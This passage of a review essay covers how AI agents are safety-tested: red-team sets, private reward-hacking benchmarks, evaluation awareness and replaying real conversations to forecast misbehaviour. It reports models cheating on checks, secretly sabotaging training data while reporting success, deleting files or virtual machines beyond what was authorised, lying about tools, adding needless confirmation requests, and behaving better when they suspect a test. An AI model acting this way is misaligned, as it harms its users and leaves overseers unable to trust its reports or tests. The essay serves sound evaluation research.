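| MetaGPT | 25.0% | 2.5% | 72.6% |

The commercial assistants did four to seven percentage points worse than ReAct and OpenCodeInterpreter. They failed to carry out the operation about as often but refused only about half as often. Guo and colleagues suggest the products may prioritize helpfulness over security.

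MetaGPT does not fit this pattern. It had by far the lowest rate of harm even though it refused least. In almost three quarters of cases it neither refused nor achieved the harmful result, so its low rate of harm probably reflects incompetence more than caution. If it became better at programming, that rate could rise a lot even if it refused just as often.

The products ran on their own default models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the product from that of the model. The researchers also ran the code from each product's answer in their own test environment. The 62.6% for Cursor is therefore the share of requests for which its code did the harmful thing when run, without accounting for any confirmation step or sandbox in the product. Both products have changed a great deal since, and Cursor's users have largely moved from completion to agents. The finding is better evidence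 that research agents can be a poor guide to products than of how safe Cursor is now.

Changing the red-team set affected the results more than changing from a research agent to a product. ReAct and OpenCodeInterpreter had almost the same rate of harm on the risky operations. But ReAct's rate was 65.6% on the 160 malware prompts in RedCode-Gen and 66.5% on RMCBench, while OpenCodeInterpreter's rates were 9.4% and 18.7%. Each set was scored differently, which may explain some of the variation within each agent's results, but both agents were scored the same way on each set. An evaluator who used only the risky operations would have concluded that the two agents were about equally safe.

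### Ranking models on private tests

The security company Gray Swan launched a more current test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its researchers write the test items and keep them private so that developers can't train models on them. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without properly doing the task. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

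In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. This is much closer to an everyday failure than a request for malware is, because the task is legitimate and nobody asks for the harm.

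Gray Swan describes the benchmark as measuring how often agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks". The result doesn't mean that a developer who uses Gemini 3.8 Flash should expect it to cheat on three tasks in five, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to detect cheating and many real tasks may offer no tempting shortcut. The average also gives each scenario equal weight, however common it is in real work. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model could be harmless to a developer who never meets that one situation, while the second could cause trouble in any of them.

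The scores are more useful for ranking. A different choice of scenarios is unlikely to reverse a gap as large as 0.8% versus 62.8%, but it could easily reverse a gap of a few points. Because the items are private, outsiders can't check how closely the scenarios match their own work.

Research on general chat shows how much a ranking of models can depend on the prompts. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new safety prompts from records of real AI incidents and compared the resulting ranking with one based on nine older tests. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of −0.016 (1 means complete agreement, 0 no relation and −1 reverse order). The older ranking averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and two tests of whether their answers contain harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, so the two rankings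 put about five in six pairs of models in the same order.

The new prompts were not real requests either, and Deniz and colleagues selected them partly because models disagreed on them. Their result still suggests that a ranking is more likely to hold on new prompts if the test measures a single kind of behaviour. Gray Swan helps by publishing a separate score for each benchmark. But its reward-hacking score still combines different behaviours, such as tampering with a scorer and deleting another team's file, and a company might care about one much more than the other.

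Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models, and reports having 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. These conversations may be closer to real attacks than prompts written by a few researchers. But competitors know they are taking part in a test, and may want different things from an assistant than criminals do.

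## Models that recognise a test

A model attacked in a red-teaming competition can often recognise that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model's output mentions it. If evaluation awareness changes how the model behaves, more representative prompts alone will not make the test reliable.

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the simplest measure is to search that text for remarks that the situation may be a test. This misses any recognition that the model does not write down, and it depends on how much of the reasoning an evaluator can see. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no such remarks from GPT-5, but they could not read its reasoning. A remark also doesn't always show that a model believes it is being tested. Other models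 in the study often mentioned a possible test, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

A second measure is to show a model the finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. This measures what the model can recognise when asked, but it may not have considered the question while it worked. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) also found the answers hard to interpret, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked to rate the realism of transcripts from 0 to 10, sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. The rate at which a model identifies tests as tests therefore means little unless the evaluator also knows how often it mistakes real use for a test.

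For the third measure, realism win rate, a judge model sees a test transcript beside a real one and must pick the test, even if it would label both as tests when shown them separately. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks wrongly, and 50% means that it cannot tell the two apart. The result depends heavily on the real transcripts used for comparison. If they are all minor bug fixes, the judge can pick the more dramatic transcript every time without detecting anything artificial about it.

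A judge comparing two transcripts also has an easier job than a model in the middle of a test, which has nothing to compare its situation with. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats stated suspicion as a lower limit on evaluation awareness, and the ability to pick out tests as probably close to an upper limit. In one of the paper's experiments, more realistic tests cut Claude Opus 4.7's average score for stated suspicion from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, but Opus 4.7 still identified the test 89% of the time when it had to compare transcripts.

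### How GPT-5.2 classified real conversations and tests

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2 in three ways, using real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and six groups of standard tests. In the replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply to the opening of a real conversation. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its makers intend) and for any reasoning about how somebody would oversee or check its work.

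| Source of the transcript | Classed as a test | Reasoning stated an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
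| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

GPT-5.2 recognised the two private tests almost as reliably as the public ones, so it did not need to have seen a benchmark before. It could often recognise a test from its format alone. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

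GPT-5.2 classed every SWE-bench transcript as a test when asked, but reasoned about oversight in fewer than a third of them. Recognising a test when asked is therefore much more common than reasoning about it during the work. GPT-5.2 never described SWE-bench as an alignment test, correctly, because SWE-bench measures skill.

Tests could still mislead badly. Going by the first column, a model that behaved well only when it would class the situation as a test would pass nearly every standard test but behave well in only about one real conversation in 19. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.2 does this, although Williams and colleagues found that suspicion and reasoning about oversight affected its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

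The real conversations excluded Codex, so the table does not compare coding tests with real coding sessions. GPT-5.2 might also treat a real session in which an agent edits files and runs commands as a possible test. Kissane and colleagues did compare coding tests with real coding sessions, using a Claude model.

### Giving the auditor real materials

Kissane and colleagues worked with Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits. An auditor model receives a short description of a scenario and acts it out for the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the system prompt, plays the user, defines the tools and makes up the result of every tool call. By default it also has to invent the project's code, and a capable target may notice that the invented files look wrong.

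The team gave the auditor an indexed library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. For a scenario about broken plotting code, for example, the library contained a real bug from Matplotlib, a popular plotting program.

They tried this on five scenarios designed to tempt an agent into reward hacking. In each, the target had to fix a bug, but one of the project's tests was impossible to pass, and the user had told the target not to modify the tests. The auditor ran each scenario ten times with the library and ten times without it, for a total of 100 audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. The judge compared each audit with 25 of Kissane's own Claude Code sessions.

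The library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Real system prompts and tools also raised it substantially without the codebases. When the codebases matched the scenarios less closely, the audits were only slightly less realistic. The library also helped in three scenarios with ordinary programming tasks and no temptation to cheat.

The target's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the unrealistic surroundings had not been hiding a much higher rate. But with only 50 audits in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The more realistic audits were also far from convincing, since the judge still identified them about two-thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it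 is being tested. They repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking. It cheated slightly more often in the more realistic audits, but the margins of error were wide.

### When the task itself gives the test away

The library of real materials helped little in a more dramatic scenario, in which the target learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. Kissane and colleagues compared these audits with a mix of real Claude Code sessions and real chats, some of them harmful or unusual. Adding the library to the original scenario left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

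Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describe two ways a model can recognise a test. Environment-driven recognition comes from flaws in the simulation, such as a tool that returns an obviously fake result. Task-driven recognition comes from what the model is asked to do. Even in a perfect simulation of a company, asking a coding agent to help shut itself down would look suspicious, because few real users ask for that.

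To separate the two, the team collected records of the institute's own work with Claude Code and had a model summarise the tasks. The team also reconstructed Claude Code's system prompt and tools by intercepting its messages to Anthropic, and an auditor used them to act out the same tasks. Three Claude models then tried to tell these simulated sessions from the real ones. Two did worse than chance, and the third, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

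All three models could recognise the test when the simulated surroundings were the same but the tasks were different. These tasks gave the target opportunities to sabotage AI safety research at the company where it supposedly worked. In their explanations, the models often mentioned how sensitive the situation was and how much was at stake.

A test can still be valid if the task itself leads the model to recognise it as a test. Souly and colleagues argue that if real use contained the same tasks in the same proportions, the model would be just as likely to classify them as tests there, so the test would still represent real use. For example, a request for malware may look like a test to the model whether it comes from an evaluator or a criminal.

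Kissane and colleagues found that when Sonnet 4.5 compared real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick the harmful chats as tests and the Claude Code sessions as real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. The team also gave the opening messages of real harmful chats to Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and about 1% of each model's replies suggested that the conversation might be a test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a malware test looks artificial should therefore compare it with real requests for malware, which are hard to obtain, as the usage logs show.

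Many failures of coding agents start from ordinary tasks, such as tidying up a project or fixing a bug. In tests built on such tasks, a model is more likely to recognise the test from the environment than from the task itself, and evaluators can make the environment more realistic.

### Realistic prompts in unrealistic conversations

More realistic user prompts may achieve little on their own. A companion experiment to the study by Kissane and colleagues tested this in general chat, using five scenarios that check whether a model flatters or agrees with users too readily. The auditor could call a second model that had seen many real WildChat messages and wrote new ones in the same style. This raised the win rate of the first message from 23% to 47%, so the judge could hardly tell it from a real one. But the win rate of the whole conversation did not improve.

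The judge's explanations suggest why. They cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of cases without the message writer and in 7% with it. Even with the message writer, they still cited the harmful subject matter and how neatly the story developed. According to the judge, real people in a crisis rarely describe it in such an orderly sequence. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited harmful content but rarely a neat story, so the neatness was a flaw in the audits.

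Simulated coding sessions probably have the same weakness. A test that begins with a real request could still go more smoothly than the sessions in the usage logs.

### Real scaffolds and repeated criticism

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make whole audits more realistic in two ways. The first, critique refinement, revises each of the auditor's actions, such as a user message or a tool result, before the target sees it. A copy of the target explains what would make the auditor's draft look more like real use, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the more convincing version. In the main experiment, the auditor made four separate drafts of every action and revised each twice, and the copy then picked one in a knockout tournament.

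The second method, DISH, runs the target model inside the real Claude Code, Codex or Gemini scaffold and intercepts the messages between them. The target therefore receives the product's own system prompt, tools and automatic reminders, but the auditor still writes the user's messages and makes up the tool results.

The table gives realism win rates for critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios and for DISH on 24 coding scenarios, half of which reworded the other half. In both cases, the target model was also the judge.

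| Target | Varied scenarios: standard audit | Varied: critique refinement | Coding: standard audit | Coding: DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but every rate stayed well below 50%. The gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the two methods gave the best result for every model on the coding scenarios, though the result for GPT-5.5 was only 9%.

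Most of the coding scenarios involved unusual temptations, such as an opportunity for the model to copy itself elsewhere. To prevent the task itself from revealing the test, the team took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor act out the rest and compared the result with the original session. Neither method on its own raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%. Souly and colleagues had found that earlier models were near chance at spotting simulations of ordinary tasks. Newer models may be better at this, but the two teams also used different simulations and comparisons, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

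The win rate came closer to parity, at 49.5%, when Williams and colleagues continued real coding sessions from internal Codex use with simulated tool results. However, the judge compared only what came after the real opening that both versions shared.

Win rates above 50% can also mislead. After critique refinement in a separate experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, picked the audit as the real conversation 83% of the time, up from 66%. This shows that Haiku noticed a difference between the two but had the wrong idea of what real use looks like. A stronger judge might still spot the audits easily.

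As the auditor's actions became more realistic, the audits also drifted away from the behaviour they were supposed to test. A measure of how well audits of GPT-5.5 kept to their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared critique refinement with longer audits that used a similar amount of computing power and let the auditor go back and try other approaches. The longer audits found more concerning behaviour but were less realistic. They are better for finding failures, while realistic audits are more useful for judging how a model would behave outside a test.

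### Does recognition change behaviour?

How much evaluation awareness undermines a test depends on whether it affects what the model does, and in which direction.

The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and several results for Claude fit this. In a system card for Claude Opus, Anthropic reported less misaligned behaviour in runs where the model said it suspected a test. Misaligned behaviour rose when Anthropic reduced this suspicion through steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs. Anthropic found that reducing evaluation awareness had the same effect in Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

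Steering experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of suspicious and unsuspicious runs, since those runs may differ in other ways. But steering can have side effects, and might make a model misbehave by disrupting its reasoning. Steering can still be a useful precaution, and Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, suggest that evaluators could use it to make safety tests more reliable.

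Results for Gemini point in both directions. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examines runs in which Gemini's reasoning clearly treated a scenario as artificial. Overall, Gemini acted unethically almost as often in these runs as in general. The rate depended on what kind of artificial situation Gemini took it to be:

- If Gemini suspected a trap or a safety test, it behaved unethically less often than usual.
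- If it took the scenario for a puzzle or a test of skill, or for a simulation without real consequences, it behaved unethically more often.

In one test, Gemini had 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1,024. A program reported whether each guess was too high or too low, but gave the wrong direction 30% of the time. The answer was in a file that Gemini could open, and the instructions prohibited cheating. Gemini often looked at the answer or got around the puzzle another way, even when the instructions allowed it to give up. In another test, where the task conflicted with ethical considerations, Gemini called the situation "a classic AI ethics test" and then manipulated data anyway, praising the cleverness of the puzzle.

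Google DeepMind acknowledges that these results do not prove that Gemini cheats because it sees the situation as a puzzle. Gemini might decide to cheat for some other reason and describe the situation as a puzzle afterwards. The researchers doubt this, because a test normally scores what a model does and not how it justifies it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at AISI in July, makes a similar distinction between recognising a simulation and recognising an alignment test. A test can overstate the danger if a model attacks a website because it believes the site is fake and nobody can get hurt, and understate the danger if the model holds back because it believes somebody is checking its conduct. In a majority of runs, most of the models investigated considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated.

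Making audits more realistic has had mixed effects. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that critique refinement raised the overall score for concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered it in GPT-5.5. They cite work by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar on Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

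Recognition may not explain these changes, because the realistic audits also put the models in different situations. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5's concerning actions were often drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing after a blunt order to stop. The realistic audits were subtler and usually gave it somebody to report to, so it raised the problem inside the organisation instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the standard audits but went along with similar harm when the auditor placed it in routine work. It might have done so even if it had known that both versions were tests.

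In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put each model in charge of a fictional research project whose next training run the model had objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data for an important step with zeros and reported that the training had succeeded. It intervened covertly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made covert intervention more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the work covertly more often than any other model, and also voiced suspicion most often. Lynch and colleagues warn that both behaviours could come from recognising the scenario as a test, even in runs where the model did not mention it.

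### Telling a model what the test is for

A cleaner way to study recognition is to tell the model it is being tested and change nothing else. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with long agent tasks in which the agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Stating only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Describing the evaluation's objective shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

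Hsu and Arnesen also compared models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. A failure rate from these tests would therefore overstate the failure rate in use. Wrong guesses about a test's purpose may explain the gap, but the real situations may also be easier in other ways. OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding that its models do better in use than in tests.

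*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result from a small experiment with Claude. The experiment added a line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line may have reduced cheating in Fable 5.2 because it revealed what the benchmark measured, which would agree with Hsu and Arnesen's result. But the work took only a couple of days and tested the line in a single environment, so it is weak evidence about Fable 5.2 in general.

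peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a more ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and it cheated there. Low cheating rates on obvious traps may therefore say little about work in which the opportunity to cheat is less conspicuous. A coding agent could score well on a benchmark of such traps and still take shortcuts in a developer's project.

When a model says it suspects a test, the suspicion does not always affect its answer much. In an experiment with eight open-weight models, researchers inserted remarks about being tested into the models' reasoning, or removed them, and compared the answers. The answers changed little on questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. The experiment did not cover closed models such as Claude and GPT, or cases where a model recognised a test without saying so.

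The error that evaluation awareness introduces into a test's failure rate depends on the model and on what it infers the test is for, and a newer version of the same model may react differently. The evidence therefore does not support a single correction. An evaluator cannot assume that failures are at least as common in real use as in the test just because models behave well when watched, or at most as common just because the test was difficult.

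### How far the comparison with human subjects holds

Orne's account of demand characteristics, the cues that reveal a study's purpose to its subjects, fits these results better than a simple fear of being caught does. Hsu and Arnesen found that models respond more to a test's stated purpose than to the fact that they are being tested. Gemini's puzzle-solving also closely resembles the behaviour of the human subjects who took Orne's pointless sums for a test of endurance.

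The comparison explains less well why models do this. Developers train models on automatically scored tasks, which could teach a model to work out what earns a high score without giving it the wish to help that Orne saw in his subjects. Consistent with this, Hobbhahn describes models that search for scoring programs and reason about what the grader will reward.

Evaluators can also do things that Orne could not. They can run the same model hundreds of times, whereas a person cannot come to the same experiment fresh a second time. They can change one sentence about the purpose of the test between runs and, in many cases, read the reasoning that follows.

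Models also sometimes treat real use as a test, especially when a request is harmful or strange, whereas people seldom mistake ordinary work for an experiment. An agent that treats artificial-looking problems as puzzles may therefore do the same in a real project. For example, a developer who leaves an impossible test in the code, with the expected answers in a nearby file, has unintentionally recreated the kind of scenario that evaluators use to study cheating.

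## Replaying real conversations through a new model

Models seldom mistake ordinary use for a test, so evaluators can make a test realistic by starting from ordinary use. In deployment simulation, they take the openings of real past conversations, have a new model write the next reply, and count how often that reply is bad. Williams and colleagues tested whether these counts predict how often a model misbehaves after release.

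### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how a new model, X, will behave in ChatGPT while users are still talking to an older model, Y. The method has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, stripped of identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, in a copy of the ChatGPT environment.
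3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team fixes the instructions of a grader model for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with X, and the team compares the results with the forecast.

For example, a user might have asked Y for a spreadsheet formula, got one that didn't work and written "still broken". X would receive the whole exchange, including Y's mistake, and answer the complaint. The replay stops after that reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

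Replaying conversations applies representative design to models. Williams and colleagues sample conversations at random, much as Brunswik sampled moments of a student's day. Because the test prompts are a random sample of recent use, they need no reweighting. The forecast still assumes that people will ask the new model for the same things they asked the old one, and that the copied environment works like the real one.

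### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, Codex, and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

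The team compared the forecasts with results on OpenAI's difficult prompts, which were selected because they had caused trouble. Both methods cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three changes of model, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

Some of the simulation's advantage comes from the three cases about extremism, where the difficult prompts could not show a change. Without those, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. In the 14 cases where rates changed less, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, both little better than chance.

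Nobody knows before a release which changes will be large, so the result for all 27 cases, 20 right against 16, is a better guide to what an evaluator can expect when deciding whether to release a model.

The simulation also forecasts how often each behaviour will occur. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that probably reflects stable differences between behaviours. For example, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and copying the previous model's rates would also have ranked those two correctly.

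### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

The previous model's rates were hard to beat as a forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the real rate than GPT-5.2's real rate did for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
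|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of its previous level, but the real rate more than tripled.

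The overall comparison scores each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. If p is the forecast rate and r the real one, the score is

−[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

and lower is better. Common behaviours weigh heavily in this score, so a few of them largely decided the result. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out slightly ahead. Without lying about tools, it would have been much further behind. The finding is better read as an absence of evidence for an overall gain than as evidence that the simulation adds nothing.

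The team registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, but these did not significantly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered the new forecasts shown in the table. It later found two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured the simulation. With these corrected, the simulation still beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

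The third step, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, has succeeded once. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. Because the test was done in hindsight and on a fairly common behaviour, it is weak evidence that the audit would find a rarer one.

### Errors from prompts and errors from the environment

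A forecast can be wrong because users' requests have changed or because the copied environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment as well as on those from GPT-5.2's. In general,

forecast / real rate = (X on old openings / X on new openings) × (X on new openings / X in real use)

The first ratio compares two simulations that differ only in their openings, so it measures the effect of the shift in prompts. The second compares a simulation with real use on the same kind of openings, so it measures the error introduced by the simulated environment. These two effects can offset each other. If old openings double the simulated rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be right only by chance.

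Differences between the replay environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, but the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the replays used different software from ChatGPT to generate replies, and has since replaced that software.

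Copying real developers' requests into a bare test environment therefore corrects only the first ratio. The second may matter even more for coding agents, since the same model can cause harm far more often in one scaffold than in another.

The shift was small here because the old openings came from the same product only a few months earlier. Red-team prompts, or prompts from another product, could differ from real use far more, so the choice of prompts could still matter.

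Misbehaviour rates can change within a few months. For a typical behaviour, they varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during these periods, so the variation may not be due to changes in what users asked for. The team now thinks the most recent traffic would have given better forecasts than the long periods it sampled.

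### Why coding sessions are hard to replay

All of these forecasts are about chat, where a reply is usually text and a replay needs little else. A coding agent acts on files and other systems, and what it sees next depends on what it has just done. Suppose the old agent ran a project's tests and saw two failures. If the new agent edits a file before running them, the recorded output no longer applies. To find the true result, an evaluator needs the project exactly as it was at that moment, including uncommitted files. If the agent then queries a cloud database, the evaluator also needs the database as it was then.

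Connecting the new model to live systems would not solve this, because those systems have changed since the original conversations. It could also cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast, such as a leaked access key or a deleted table.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second model make up the tool results. They tested this in a separate study of about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees, in which GPT-5.5 took over from GPT-5.4 for the last turn. The simulator had four kinds of help:

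- the record of the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the project from the time of the session, in which it could run commands that needed no outside system
- a searchable database of commands and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

The original record also lets the simulator reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which often lead to misbehaviour. These failures can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter said that in both real and simulated sessions, models mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it. A simulator that removed every such irregularity would be less realistic.

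A judge model saw the shared opening followed by the real and the simulated ending, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, it picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs. With all four kinds of help, it did so in 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. However, the team had improved the simulator over eight rounds against judges of this kind, so another judge might do better. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

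These win rates measure only resemblance to real use (verisimilitude), whereas a forecast needs accurate rates of misbehaviour (veridicality). The team checked those rates by replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. The results were close to the rates in the real sessions and, according to OpenAI, just about within the margins of error. This is encouraging but tests only the environment, because the model and the openings were the same.

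### What the coding simulations found

In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the method to compare that model with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more in several categories, almost always in minor ways. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question. Tang and colleagues found similar complaints in public sessions.

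Serious misbehaviour, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models. At that rate, 120,000 sessions would contain about 12 cases, too few to distinguish even a 50% increase from chance.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. In one real session, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. The match between the predicted and observed increases is the best evidence so far that replay can predict a change in how coding agents behave. However, some of the openings came from sessions with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not purely a forecast.

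In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI later found roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. Errors in the simulated environment that affect both models equally cancel out in this comparison, which they would not if a simulation were compared with real use. But the result is a ratio between the two models, not a failure rate in real use.

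All of this evidence comes from OpenAI employees. In its reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the company warns against treating the results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. An OpenAI engineer may give an agent harder work on better-maintained code than a beginner building a first web application would.

### Replays without private data

Outside evaluators generally can't use this method as OpenAI does, because companies rarely share their users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time.

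That is surprisingly good for old conversations with much weaker models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion to the main study, that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. Replaying WildChat conversations even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use.

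Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to detect deception. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for deception and similar behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a larger effect for some behaviours, with the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripling.

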